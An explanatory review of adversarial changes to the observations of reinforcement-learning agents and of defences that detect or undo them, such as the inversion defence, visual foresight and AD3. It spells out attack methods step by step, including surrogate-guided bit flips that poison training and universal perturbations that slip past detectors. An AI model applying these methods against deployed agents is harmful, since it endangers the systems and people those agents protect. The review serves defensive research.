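# Detecting and undoing adversarial changes to an agent's observations, and what this costs when there is no attack

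## How false readings mislead an agent

In an adversarial change to observations, an attacker deliberately falsifies the readings that a computer program uses to choose its actions. The program may drive a car using a camera and GPS, play a video game from the pixels on a screen, or decide which machines on a company network to disconnect. By changing the readings, the attacker gains some control over the program's actions without needing access to the program itself. Some defences prepare the program to behave tolerably when its readings are false. Others try to detect and correct false readings before the program learns from them or acts on them.

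Most research on the problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a reading, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The action changes the surroundings, and the next reading arrives. A reading, which most papers call an observation, can differ from the true state, which is how the surroundings are at that step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from a reading. Many agents base their policy on Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action there and follows its policy afterwards. In this total, each reward is usually multiplied by a factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay.

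Suppose a delivery robot has a distance sensor and two actions, driving on and turning. With four metres of clear floor ahead, driving on has a Q-value of 8 and turning has 5. With a box 40 centimetres ahead, driving on has −10 and turning has 4. If the box is there but the sensor reports four metres, the robot drives into it. The Q-values are correct, but the false reading makes the robot use the ones for a clear floor.

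Researchers first found this weakness in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), Behzadan and Munir showed in 2017 that similar attacks work on a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent whose neural network estimates the Q-values.

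### When the attack comes and how large it can be

In a test-time attack, the attacker falsifies the agent's readings after the agent has finished learning. Each false reading can make the agent choose a worse action at that step, which can leave it in the wrong state and so harm later steps.

In a training-time attack, the attacker falsifies readings while the agent is learning, which damages the policy it learns. A DQN learns from records of the current reading, the action taken, the reward and the next reading. It moves the Q-value of the action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next reading, so a false next reading gives it a wrong target. A false current reading makes it update the Q-value for the wrong reading. For example, if the robot's sensor reports four clear metres before every collision in training, the robot learns that driving down a clear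 corridor ends in a crash, and it may keep avoiding clear corridors long after the attack ends.

If an attacker could replace every reading with anything, the readings would be worthless to the agent. Researchers therefore assume an attack budget, which limits how much the attacker can change. When a reading is a list of yes-or-no items, such as whether each machine on a network is compromised, the budget is a number k, and the attacker may flip up to k items per step.

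Other readings are lists of measurements or pixel values, and the attacker can usually shift every number, but only slightly. Researchers call the change a perturbation, δ, and the agent sees s + δ instead of the true reading s. They require the size of δ to be at most ε, and the rule for measuring that size is called a norm. Suppose the true reading is (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) and the false one is (0.54, 0.17, 0.90), so δ = (0.04, −0.03, 0). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single shift, ignoring signs, which is 0.04. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the shifts, again ignoring signs, which is 0.07. If ε = 0.05, the attacker may make this change under the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm but not under the ℓ1 norm.

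The limit on how much an attacker can change the agent's observations, ε, normally applies to each step separately. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) instead sets one ε for a whole run of the task, which the attacker can spread over many steps or use up at a single decisive moment.

A very small ε can be enough to mislead an agent. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked a DQN that played the Atari game Pong. They changed each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 1/255 (ε = 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm), which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The agent's average score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

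### A model in which only the reading changes

The same paper introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), the formal model on which much later work builds. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards R and the probabilities p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The SA-MDP adds an attacker and, for every true state s, a set B(s) of readings that the attacker may show the agent. In the Pong experiment, B(s) holds every image within 1/255 of the real one. At each step the attacker sees s and picks a reading ŝ from B(s), and the agent picks its action a from ŝ. The next state still follows p(s′|s,a), because the attacker changes only the reading and not the true state. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from wrong GPS coordinates and hits a wall.

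For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the worst possible attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

where π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the agent picks action a on reading ŝ. The false reading enters only there, and everything else in the formula runs on the true state. An attacker who greased the floor would change p instead, and Schott and colleagues class that separately, as an alteration of the environment's dynamics.

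The partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of imperfect sensors, assumes that each state produces each reading with a fixed probability. For example, a thermometer might be off by a degree one time in ten. This assumption does not fit an attacker, who picks whichever reading hurts the agent most and changes that choice when the agent's policy changes.

When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the actions are false readings and the reward is the agent's loss. A best attack therefore exists, and an attacker can approximate it by reinforcement learning without looking inside the agent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, did this with simulated walking robots. Earlier attacks had made the robots stop, while the learned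 attack made them move away from their goal. The paper also has an agent cross a small grid towards a target, past traps. The agent's policy comes from exact tables rather than a neural network, and the attacker may only report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The agent still walks into a trap repeatedly, so making neural networks less sensitive to small changes in their input will not remove this weakness.

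### No policy need be best from every start

An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that there may be no such policy once an attacker chooses the agent's readings, at least among stationary policies, which look only at the current reading and apply the same rule at every step.

Their proof uses three states in a ring and two actions, staying and moving on. The agent earns a point only when it moves on from state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3. Without an attacker, the best policy does this at every step, which is worth 100 from any start with γ = 0.99. An attacker who can report any state as any other reports state 1 as state 2, so the agent stays where it should move, and reports states 2 and 3 as state 1, so the agent moves where it should stay and the policy earns nothing.

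| Policy, under the worst attack | Start in 1 | Start in 2 | Start in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No policy is best from every starting state, because it would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3 and more than nothing from state 1. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must stay at every step, whatever reading the attacker shows. But then it also stays in state 1 and earns nothing. If it moves on for even one reading, the attacker can show that reading in states 2 and 3 and lower its reward there. So the defender has to decide which starting states matter most. The coin-tossing policy also beats every deterministic policy from state 1, whereas in ordinary decision processes randomness is never needed.

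Zhang and colleagues left open whether an agent with a memory of past readings could escape the problem. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) used the three-state example to prove that it cannot. An attacker can report state 1 at every step, which makes the remembered readings useless. A best policy does exist when the probability of each starting state is given, and they show how to approximate it.

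Memory can still help an agent under attack. Kaplowitz and colleagues report that the agent's value on a 12-decision stretch of the Atari game Freeway was 0.857 with no attacker. Under attack, it was 0.817 when both sides had memory and about 0.759 when neither did. They had to add uncertainty about the opening screen because, with the default start, the agent could play perfectly without using its observations. In a small game they designed, memory on both sides instead cut the agent's value from 0.25 to 0, because the attacker could use it too.

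### Enduring false readings

One response is to leave the false reading in place and train a policy that can endure it. Three such methods serve as yardsticks in many later experiments:

- SA-DQN, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, trains a DQN with a penalty wherever a perturbation within the budget could change its preferred action.
- WocaR-DQN, from Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimates the lowest total reward that an attacker could force on the agent and trains the agent to raise it, without training an attacker.
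- ATLA, from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, trains an agent and a learned attacker in turns.

An older method mixed attacked images into the training data, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes its gains as limited. In the Pong test, an agent trained this way still scored −21 under attack, while SA-DQN scored 21. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no perturbation within the budget would change any of SA-DQN's actions in Pong. In RoadRunner, another Atari game, they could prove this for just under half of its actions.

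The theory behind SA-DQN's penalty is less reassuring than those scores. It bounds the agent's loss by a constant times the largest change that a permitted false reading can make to the action probabilities. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest reward. At γ = 0.99, it is about 19,800 times the largest reward, although the agent's total reward can never exceed 100 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the probabilities shift by a percent or less.

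Endurance training has other weak points. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points out that an ATLA agent may adapt to the particular attacker it faced in training. Agents can also become too cautious. When Li and colleagues trained agents to be increasingly risk-averse, the reward the agents could guarantee under attack first rose and then fell. Schott and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a policy that must cope equally well with every conceivable change gives all actions the same probability. The coin-tosser in the three-state example is such a policy, and no attacker can fool it because it ignores its readings.

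### Restoring the true reading

The alternative is to keep a policy that relies on its readings, and to detect and repair the false ones. The defender first decides whether a reading is suspect. If it is, the defender repairs it by replacing it with an estimate of the true reading, and the agent acts on the repaired reading or learns from it. A simpler variant discards suspect readings. Schott and colleagues note that this suits settings where readings arrive continuously and the agent need not act on each one.

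To repair a reading, the defender must work out which true states could have produced it. These states form the belief set. Suppose a reading has ten yes-or-no items and the attacker can flip at most two. The true state may match the reading, differ from it in one item (10 ways) or differ in two (45 ways), so the belief set has 56 members. In the three-state example, the belief set always contains all three states, so the defender can never rule any out from a single reading. The defender needs further evidence, such as earlier readings, a second sensor or knowledge of which states are common.

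The belief set also depends on the assumed budget (k′ or ε′), which is the attack budget the defender plans for. A defender who assumes one flip has only 11 candidates, but if the attacker flipped two items, the true state is not among them. A defender who assumes three flips has 176 candidates, so the choice is harder.

Restoration can go wrong in three ways, all of which can happen to the delivery robot. In a missed attack, the defender accepts the false report of four clear metres and the robot hits the box, as it would have with no defence. In a false alarm, the corridor is clear, but the defender distrusts the sensor and substitutes a reading that shows a box, so the robot turns away unnecessarily. In a wrong repair, the defender rightly rejects the reading of four metres but substitutes two metres, and the robot still hits the box.

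The harm from these errors depends on the action that follows. A false alarm is harmless if the repaired reading leads to the same action as the original, and a missed perturbation is harmless if it is too small to change the agent's choice. The share of false readings a detector catches is therefore a poor guide to how much reward the agent keeps. Errors during training can have longer-lasting effects, because the agent stores the wrong repair and learns from it as if it were true.

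When there is no attack, any loss from the repairs starts with a false alarm. A defence that repairs every reading without checking it first in effect raises a false alarm at every step. These losses lower clean performance, the reward that the agent earns with its defence running and no attacker present.

An attacker may also study the defence. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the agent's policy and every defence in place. In such an adaptive attack, the attacker can search for false readings that the detector will accept, or that the defender will repair into something worse.

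## Finding and reversing flipped readings during training

An attacker who wants to falsify a few readings has to choose which ones. A defender who can guess how the attacker chooses can run the same search in reverse, looking for the changes that would undo the attack. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) built their "inversion defence" on this idea in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*. It deals with training-time attacks by repairing each suspect reading before the agent learns from it.

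### The network and its defender

The agent protects an emulated computer network of 100 machines (nodes) and 172 links. An intruder already controls a few nodes and spreads along the links towards a critical server. The agent must keep the intruder out of the server while keeping as many nodes as possible connected to it. A central controller, which can monitor and reconfigure the whole network, supplies the agent's readings and carries out its actions.

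Each reading is a list of 272 bits, one for each node and link. A node's bit is 1 if the node is compromised and 0 if healthy, and a link's bit is 1 if the link is up and 0 if down. The node bits come from a detection system with a 90% detection rate, so the readings contain some errors even before anyone falsifies them. Han and colleagues found that any detection rate of 75% or more gave much the same results.

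At each step the agent can do one of four things:

- isolate one node and patch it
- reconnect one node and its links
- move the critical server to a prepared alternative location
- do nothing

Isolating a node stops the intruder from spreading through it, but it also cuts that node off from the server, and perhaps healthy nodes behind it as well. The reward reflects this trade-off. The agent receives −1 if the intruder takes the critical server or if the action is invalid, such as isolating a node that is already isolated. Otherwise the reward at step t is

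r = 1 − α(U/N)βᵗ − C·c·βᵗ − M

where U is the number of nodes that cannot reach the server, N is the total number of nodes, C is the number of nodes the intruder took during this step and c is the penalty for each of them. M is the cost of moving the server, and it is zero if the agent does not move it. The constants α and β are at least 1. When β is above 1, the same damage costs more at later steps, which pushes the agent to stop the intruder quickly. With α = 1 and β = 1.1, for example, ten unreachable nodes cost 0.11 at step 1 and 0.16 at step 5.

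Han and colleagues trained two types of agent, a double DQN (DDQN) and A3C. A DDQN uses one neural network to pick the best next action and another to estimate that action's value, which makes overestimates less common. A3C learns action probabilities directly and runs several copies of the agent in parallel.

The intruder knows only part of the network and can spread only along links it knows. In the first setup it sees 34 nodes and 46 links, and in the second 51 nodes and 80 links. When nobody falsifies the readings, the best policy in the first setup isolates four nodes in a particular order and saves 92 of the 100 nodes. In the second setup it isolates five and saves 82.

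### How the attacker chooses the false readings

The attacker changes the next reading s′ in each of the agent's training records (s, a, s′, r), so the agent receives (s, a, s′ + δ, r′) instead. The change δ can include false positives, which show healthy nodes as compromised, and false negatives, which show compromised nodes as healthy. The attacker does not change the link bits.

Many attacks on agents that read images work by calculating which small shift in each pixel would do the most harm. This method does not work on bits, which can only flip. Han and colleagues therefore considered other attacks, including random flips, tampering with about 5% of the rewards, and flips chosen to lower the agent's reward. In preliminary trials, the most harmful attack flipped the bits that made the agent least likely to take its best action.

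To find those flips, the attacker needs the agent's Q-values but has no access to the agent. So the attacker trains a separate DDQN, known as a surrogate, on the visible part of the network and uses its Q-values instead. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Find the action a′ with the highest Q-value in the true next reading s′.
2. Flip the bit of one node, write down the new Q-value of a′, and flip the bit back.
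3. Repeat this for every node whose reading the attacker is able to falsify.
4. Among the compromised nodes, report as healthy the k nodes whose flips gave a′ the lowest Q-values. Among the healthy nodes, report as compromised the k nodes whose flips did the same.

Against A3C, the attacker picks the flips that most reduce the probability of a′. Han and colleagues tested attacks with one false reading of each kind per step (1+1) and with two of each kind (2+2).

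They also assumed that an attacker could falsify the readings of only some visible nodes. To choose these nodes, they first ran the 1+1 attack without this limit and noted which nodes it chose most often. They then limited the attacker to false positives at the top four, six or eight of these nodes and false negatives at the top two. Allowing false negatives at more nodes made no obvious difference.

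The attack worked against both types of agent, although the surrogate was always a DDQN. Han and colleagues conclude that keeping the agent's model secret is not an effective defence. The attack was generally stronger when the attacker could see 51 nodes instead of 34, which they attribute to the surrogate being more like the real agent.

More false readings per step did not always do more harm. When the attacker could choose among six nodes for false positives, the 1+1 attack was more effective than the 2+2 attack. Han and colleagues suggest this was because the smaller attack could poison more training steps. An attacker's strength therefore depends on the number of steps affected as well as the attack budget per step.

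### Running the search in reverse

The attacker looks for the δ that makes Q(s′ + δ, a′) as small as possible. The defender receives s′ + δ and looks for a correction δ′ that makes Q(s′ + δ + δ′, a′) as large as possible. Ideally δ′ = −δ, so the repaired reading is exactly s′.

The defender does not know which nodes the attacker can see or falsify, and so has to test all 100. Nor does the defender know how many readings the attacker falsifies, and has to assume a number k′ of each kind. The procedure in the paper has four steps:

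1. Find the action with the highest Q-value in the reading received, which may be false.
2. Flip the bit of one node, write down the new Q-value of that action, and flip the bit back. Repeat this for all the nodes.
3. Among the nodes that the reading shows as compromised, change to healthy the k′ nodes whose flips gave the highest Q-values. Among the nodes it shows as healthy, change to compromised the k′ nodes whose flips gave the highest.
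4. Return the record with the repaired reading in place of the received one.

For A3C, the defender maximises the probability of the action instead of its Q-value. The defender can then train the agent on the repaired record alone or on both the original and the repaired records. Training on both keeps true readings in the data even if the defender wrongly changes them, but the agent also learns from any false readings in the original.

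The procedure leaves the reward r′ unchanged. The reward depends on how many nodes the intruder has just taken, so false readings can distort it too. The repaired record may then combine a correct reading with a wrong reward.

### An example with three nodes

Han and colleagues note that the correction may not match the attacker's change exactly. A small example, which is an analysis of the procedure and not a result from their paper, shows when it matches and when it fails.

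Suppose a network has three nodes and the agent has two actions, x and y. The reading 110 means that the first two nodes are compromised and the third is healthy. For simplicity, the attacker and the defender each flip one bit of either kind, whereas the paper's procedure flips k′ bits of each kind.

| Reading | Q-value of x | Q-value of y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 5 |
| 000 | 6 | 3 |
| 110 | 4 | 3 |
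| 101 | 7 | 2 |
| 010 | 5 | 7 |
| 111 | 2 | 4 |

The true reading is 100, where the best action, x, has a Q-value of 8. Flipping one bit would lower this value to 6 (reading 000), 4 (110) or 7 (101), so the attacker shows 110. The agent would still choose x on this reading, but the attack harms its learning because the best action at the next reading appears to be worth 4 instead of 8.

The defender receives 110, sees that x is the best action there, and tests the three possible flips. The Q-value of x is 5 for 010, 8 for 100 and 2 for 111. The defender picks 100, which is the true reading.

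Now suppose that the Q-values for 110 are 4 for x and 6 for y. The attacker still shows 110, because x has its lowest value there. But y is now the best action on the false reading, so the defender looks for the flip that gives y the highest Q-value. The flips give y a Q-value of 7 (reading 010), 5 (reading 100) and 4 (reading 111), so the defender picks 010. The attacker falsified one bit, but the repaired reading has two wrong bits. y is also the best action on the repaired reading, although x is better in the true state.

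The repair went wrong because the defender used the false reading to decide which action was best. A defender who knew that x was the right action would have recovered 100. The defence is therefore least reliable against attacks that change which action looks best, and these attacks do the most immediate damage. An adaptive attacker could search for such false readings.

A wrong repair can still help. In the second case, the true value of the next reading is 8, the attack lowers it to 6, and the repair raises it to 7. The repaired reading is further from the true reading than the attacked one is, but the value the agent learns from is closer to the true value. The defender always picks flips that make the chosen action look good, which counteracts an attacker who makes good actions look bad, even when they flip different bits.

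#### When there is nothing to repair

Suppose there is no attack, so the defender receives the true reading 100, and the original Q-values apply. If the defender has to flip one bit, the value of x becomes 6 (reading 000), 4 (reading 110) or 7 (reading 101). All three are worse than its current value of 8, but the defender picks the best of them and changes 100 to 101, which makes a healthy node appear compromised.

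Letting the defender choose "no change" prevents this error, because 8 is higher than 7. The paper's procedure doesn't have this option. Only a node with a higher Q-value can replace a node already on the list of corrections, so the procedure changes some readings at every step, even when there is no attack.

The "no change" option would not prevent every error of this kind. If the true reading is 101, x has a value of 7, but flipping the third bit gives 100, where x has a value of 8. The defender would then report a compromised node as healthy although nobody had attacked. This happens because the search picks the reading in the belief set that looks most favourable for the agent and ignores how likely each reading is.

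#### Testing one flip at a time

The defender tests each flip separately and then makes the best ones together, so it can miss false readings that matter only in combination. Suppose the intruder can reach the server through either of two gateways, and the attacker falsely reports both as compromised. Changing only one back to healthy barely raises any Q-value, because the other still appears to give the intruder a way in. Both corrections therefore rank low, although making them together would raise the Q-value a lot.

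The search also depends on Q-values that the agent is still learning. Early in training, these are little better than guesses, and so are any repairs based on them. Later, the Q-values reflect any false readings and wrong repairs the agent has learned from.

### Four tests

Han and colleagues tested the defence in the second setup, where the attacker sees 51 nodes. They used the strongest attack they had found, which adds two false positives and two false negatives per step, choosing the false positives from eight nodes and the false negatives from two. In three tests, the defender assumed too few false readings, the right number or too many. In the fourth, the defender assumed two of each kind per step, but there was no attack.

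The table shows how many node readings could be wrong after each repair. These counts are calculated from the steps of the procedure, assuming that the attacker and the defender both make all their changes and that the detection system makes no errors of its own.

| False readings added | Number the defender assumes | Wrong after repair, at best | Wrong after repair, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2+2 | 1+1 | 2 | 6 |
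| 2+2 | 2+2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2+2 | 3+3 | 2 | 10 |
| None | 2+2 | 4 | 4 |

Without the defence, the intruder took the critical server in almost 100% of the runs. With it, the intruder succeeded in less than 30% on average over the first three tests. So the defence helped a great deal even though the defender's assumption was wrong in two of the three tests. However, those assumptions were off by only one reading of each kind (for larger errors, see "When the defender assumes the wrong budget"). A failure rate approaching 30% is also still high for the server the defence is meant to protect.

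When there was no attack, the agent still learned the best policy in most runs. In the DDQN runs that fell short, it saved 81 nodes instead of 82. The loss was small even though the procedure, as written, replaces four true readings with false ones at every step. A likely reason is that the defender chooses changes that favour the action the agent already prefers, so they seldom push it towards a different one. The attacker makes the same number of changes but chooses them to steer the agent away from its preferred action.

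### Why the search slows training

The attacker has to test at most ten nodes per step, eight for false positives and two for false negatives. The defender has to test all 100 nodes, running the neural network on a slightly different reading each time. Han and colleagues report that the attacker's tests caused no obvious delay in training, but that the defence slows training significantly.

The defender tests flips one at a time because testing combinations would take far longer. Suppose a reading shows 10 nodes as compromised and 90 as healthy, and the defender assumes a 2+2 attack. There are 45 ways to choose two of the 10 nodes and 4,005 ways to choose two of the 90. An exhaustive search would have to test 45 × 4,005 = 180,225 combinations at every step, about 1,800 times as many as the 100 single flips.

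Han and colleagues propose testing only the nodes whose false readings do the most damage. This would speed up the search, but the defender would miss false readings at all the other nodes.

### An earlier defence that did not carry over

The inversion defence replaced a simpler one that the same group had tried a year earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) used a network of 32 nodes and 48 links, and the attacker knew the whole network. The agent could take 68 actions: isolate any of the 32 nodes, reconnect any of them, move the server (three options), or do nothing.

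In the first experiments, the attacker reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards. This delayed the agent's learning, sometimes considerably, but the agent still found the best policy. False readings did much more harm. With one false positive and one false negative per step, and full access to the agent's model, the attacker cut the average number of nodes saved from 21 to 3.3 for the DDQN agent and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. Attacks remained effective when the attacker falsified readings only in the first three steps of each training run.

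The 2018 defence changed the rewards instead of the readings. Whenever the agent received a positive reward for an action it had not picked at random, the defender raised the reward by 5% (from 0.80 to 0.84, for example), up to a maximum of 1. The reasoning was that when an attack begins, the agent's preferred action is probably still the right one, so a small bonus encourages the agent to keep choosing it. In the 32-node network, this made training much less vulnerable. When there was no attack, the agent still learned the best policy, although the higher rewards could slow its learning.

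The following year, the same defence did not work well in the 100-node network, where the attacker knew less about the network but could falsify up to four readings per step. This result is a reason for caution about the inversion defence, which Han and colleagues tested on only one network and against one form of attack.

Their tests leave other gaps. The defender sees every node and link, and they left the case of a partial view to future work. Every reading is yes or no, so the defender can try each possible change to a node, which is impossible with continuous measurements. They tested the defence only during training. Their attacker does not know about the defence, although the 2018 paper had already listed attackers who do as a topic for later study.

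### False alerts when nobody falsifies the readings

Many readings in a working network are false even though no one planted them, because security software often mistakes ordinary activity for an attack. These false positives show how an agent copes with wrong readings when no one is trying to mislead it. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) used a cyber range, a network of virtual machines built for security exercises, to measure the effect of false positives.

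In each two-hour run, an automated tool attacked the 37-machine network, and a defender could shut machines down or block their traffic to other parts of the network. Each run's total penalty combined the damage from machines the attacker controlled with the loss from machines the defender had disabled. At each half-minute step, monitoring software reported any signs of particular attack techniques on particular machines. Each possible report had a 1.7% chance per step of appearing falsely when nobody was attacking or using the network, and a 3.3% chance when simulated users were sending emails and opening files.

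Nyberg and colleagues compared two reinforcement-learning agents trained in a simulator, one on perfect readings and the other on readings with 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. They also tested a fixed rule that responds to every alert, a defender that does nothing, and five people with experience reading security logs. The "guided" attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server, while the "exploratory" attacker chose machines more randomly.

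| Average total cost (lower is better) | Guided attacker, no users | Guided attacker, users | Exploratory attacker, no users | Exploratory attacker, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on perfect readings | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained on noisy readings | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
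| People | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

Adding users raised the three automated defenders' costs against the guided attacker by 80% to 109%, mostly because the defenders disabled machines after false alerts. The attacker also did more damage against the fixed rule and the agent trained on perfect readings, perhaps because it gained time while they dealt with the false alerts. Doing nothing had a lower cost than any of the automated defences, partly because disabling machines has a high cost in this scenario and the guided attacker takes few valuable ones.

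When the attacker was exploratory, users raised costs by only 5% to 14%. They added less confusion because this attacker's scans already set off alerts in the users' part of the network. People were best at ignoring false alerts, but only three of them faced the guided attacker and only two faced the exploratory one. Nyberg and colleagues consider their approach still far from practical use, mainly because the agents are so sensitive to false alerts.

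*The MAL Simulator* (2026), a companion study by the same group, compares these defenders in simulation, where the researchers can switch the false alerts off completely.

| Average total cost in simulation | No false readings | 1% false positives and 1% false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 81,009 | 81,336 |
| Fixed rule | 6,147 | 61,653 |
| Agent trained on perfect readings | 6,501 | 62,453 |
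| Agent trained on noisy readings | 9,614 | 60,355 |

An error rate of 1% made the fixed rule and the agent trained on perfect readings about ten times as costly. The rate applies to every possible report at every step, and each test lasted at least 500 steps. Over 500 steps, the chance that a given report appears falsely at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A defender that disables a machine after a single alert will therefore eventually disable much of the network.

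In the simulator, when there were false readings, the agent trained on noisy readings had a cost about 3% lower than the agent trained on perfect readings, but its cost was 48% higher when there were none. On the cyber range, where false alerts never stopped completely, the agent trained on noisy readings had the lower cost in every condition.

Another approach is to require stronger evidence before a defender takes disruptive action. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) report that such a system mistook harmless traffic for an attack in 1.8% of cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other methods. They tested it on recorded traffic, not on a live network.

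These results matter for the inversion defence because its repairs can create false positives. When there is no attack but the procedure assumes a 2+2 attack, it marks two of 90 healthy nodes as compromised at every step. This rate of about 2% is similar to the rate of false alerts on the cyber range. Han and colleagues found that such errors did little harm during training. If a defender ran the same procedure on a deployed agent, the agent would act on the false positives and might isolate healthy machines.

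## Detecting that a reading is false

The inversion defence changes readings at every step, whether or not anyone has falsified them. A detector can limit repairs to the steps that seem to need them. It calculates a score that tends to be unusual under attack and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The defender usually sets the threshold from scores recorded when there was no attack. A threshold closer to those normal scores catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

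### Comparing a reading with a prediction

In a video game, each frame follows largely from the previous frames and the player's actions. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used this regularity to build a defence called visual foresight. At each step, it works as follows:

1. A neural network predicts the current frame from the last few frames and the actions the agent took.
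2. The agent's policy calculates the probability of each action twice, once from the predicted frame and once from the frame received.
3. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities, ignoring signs (the ℓ1 distance).
4. If the total exceeds a threshold H, the agent acts on the predicted frame. Otherwise it acts on the frame received.

Suppose an agent can move up, move down or stay still. It assigns these actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 based on the predicted frame, and 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 based on the frame it received. The differences add up to 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.05 = 1.60, out of a possible 2. This exceeds H = 0.5, so the detector raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame, which means it will probably move up. Because the detector compares action probabilities rather than pixels, it ignores perturbations and prediction errors that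 don't affect the agent's choice.

The defence needs no examples of attacks. Lin and colleagues trained the predictor for each game on a million frames of the agent's own play, with 30% of the actions chosen at random. They tested DQN agents on five Atari games. The attacker knew the policy but not the defence, and could change each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the detection tests, the attacker falsified half of the frames, and Lin and colleagues counted only the attacks that changed the agent's action. Visual foresight compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images, and its detection score stayed high when an attack lasted 200 frames in a row. Agents that acted on the predicted frame after an alarm kept scoring well even when the attacker falsified a large share of the frames, while agents that responded with random actions did not.

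In Pong, less accurate predictors made worse detectors. Lin and colleagues therefore consider the method suitable for games and controlled settings, such as indoor robots, where a network can learn to predict the next frame accurately. Extending it to unconstrained physical settings would be much harder.

### One perturbation for every frame

The predictor relies on earlier frames, which may also be false. Lin and colleagues expected this to matter little, because the attacker designs the perturbations to fool the policy rather than the predictor. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, showed that this expectation does not always hold. They used universal perturbations, which an attacker computes once, in advance, and adds to whatever the agent sees.

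The agents read four frames at a time. One attack added the same perturbation to every frame, and another used a fixed set of four perturbations, one for each frame. The table shows average scores over ten games when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.01.

| Game and defence | No attack | New perturbation for each reading | Same perturbation on every frame | Fixed set of four perturbations |
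|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, no defence | 21 | −21 | −19.8 | −21 |
| Pong, visual foresight | 21 | 21 | 0.4 | −21 |
| Freeway, no defence | 34 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Freeway, visual foresight | 32 | 32.6 | 25.8 | 20.9 |

Visual foresight fully restored the Pong score when the attacker computed a new perturbation for each reading. Against the fixed set of four perturbations, it made no difference in Pong but preserved more than half of the Freeway score. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05, the fixed set reduced the Freeway score to zero as well. Neither universal attack takes visual foresight into account, so an attacker could defeat the defence without knowing about it.

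Tekgul and colleagues note that the defence depends on the accuracy of the predictor and the choice of H. It may also have failed because a perturbation present in all the earlier frames carried over into the predicted frame. The policy would then choose the same wrong action from the predicted and observed frames, and the detector would measure no difference.

Later work on world models, which agents use to predict the results of their actions, gives more reason to suspect that an attack will also affect the predictor. *ARB4WM* (2026) describes how a perturbed image can distort such an agent's estimate of the current state, its predictions of the future, and its next action. These agents first use an encoder to compress each image into a short list of numbers. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) proves that a robust predictor is not enough if an attacker can fool the encoder.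 If the encoder gives a false image the same numbers as a true one, the predictor must make the same prediction for both. The paper also proves that a suitable encoder can always make the model robust, but the proof does not show how to train one.

### Watching how actions follow one another

Tekgul and colleagues proposed a detector that ignores images altogether. Their Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3) relies on the observation that an agent's actions follow one another in much the same pattern from game to game, and that an attack disrupts this pattern. The defender sets it up and uses it as follows:

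1. The agent plays 12 games in a safe environment. The detector records how often each action follows each other action.
2. The agent plays another 24 safe games. The detector measures how far the pattern in each game differs from the recorded one, and the defender sets the threshold near the top of these values.
3. After deployment, the detector keeps updating the pattern for the current game. It skips the opening steps, when there are too few actions to compare.
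4. If the difference exceeds the threshold by a set margin during a certain number of steps, the detector raises an alarm.

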